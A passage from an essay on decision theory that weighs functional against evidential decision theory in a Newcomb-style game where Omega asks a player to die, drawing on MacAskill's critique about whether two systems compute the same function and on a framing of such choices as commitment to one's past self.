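A reader replied that people constantly reward those they judge to be trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about ordinary life, and it gives people a good practical reason to become trustworthy. It doesn't help much in a case where Omega appears only once, without warning, and asks someone to die.

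It can also be unclear which forecasts should matter. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends functional decision theory on the grounds that the player and the predictor compute the same function, just as someone who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42 does the same addition. MacAskill had already questioned whether there is always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It may be computing a different function, or it may be computing the same one and using the sign to mean the opposite, and nothing in the machine determines which.

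He adds that a predictor might forecast from nationality instead of simulating anybody, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. If Omega did this in the game with a reward for refusing, a player who follows functional decision theory would probably treat the forecast as a mere correlation and draw the card, even if Omega was right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential theorist with the same evidence would refuse.

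*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating these choices as cooperation with one's past self, separate from which act has the best results. In practice it would recommend the same acts. A player who agreed to die after the skull would be cooperating with an earlier self who would have wanted the gamble, while knowing that refusal was better for them now. But this player never made a promise, unlike people who sometimes keep their promises despite great harm to themselves.
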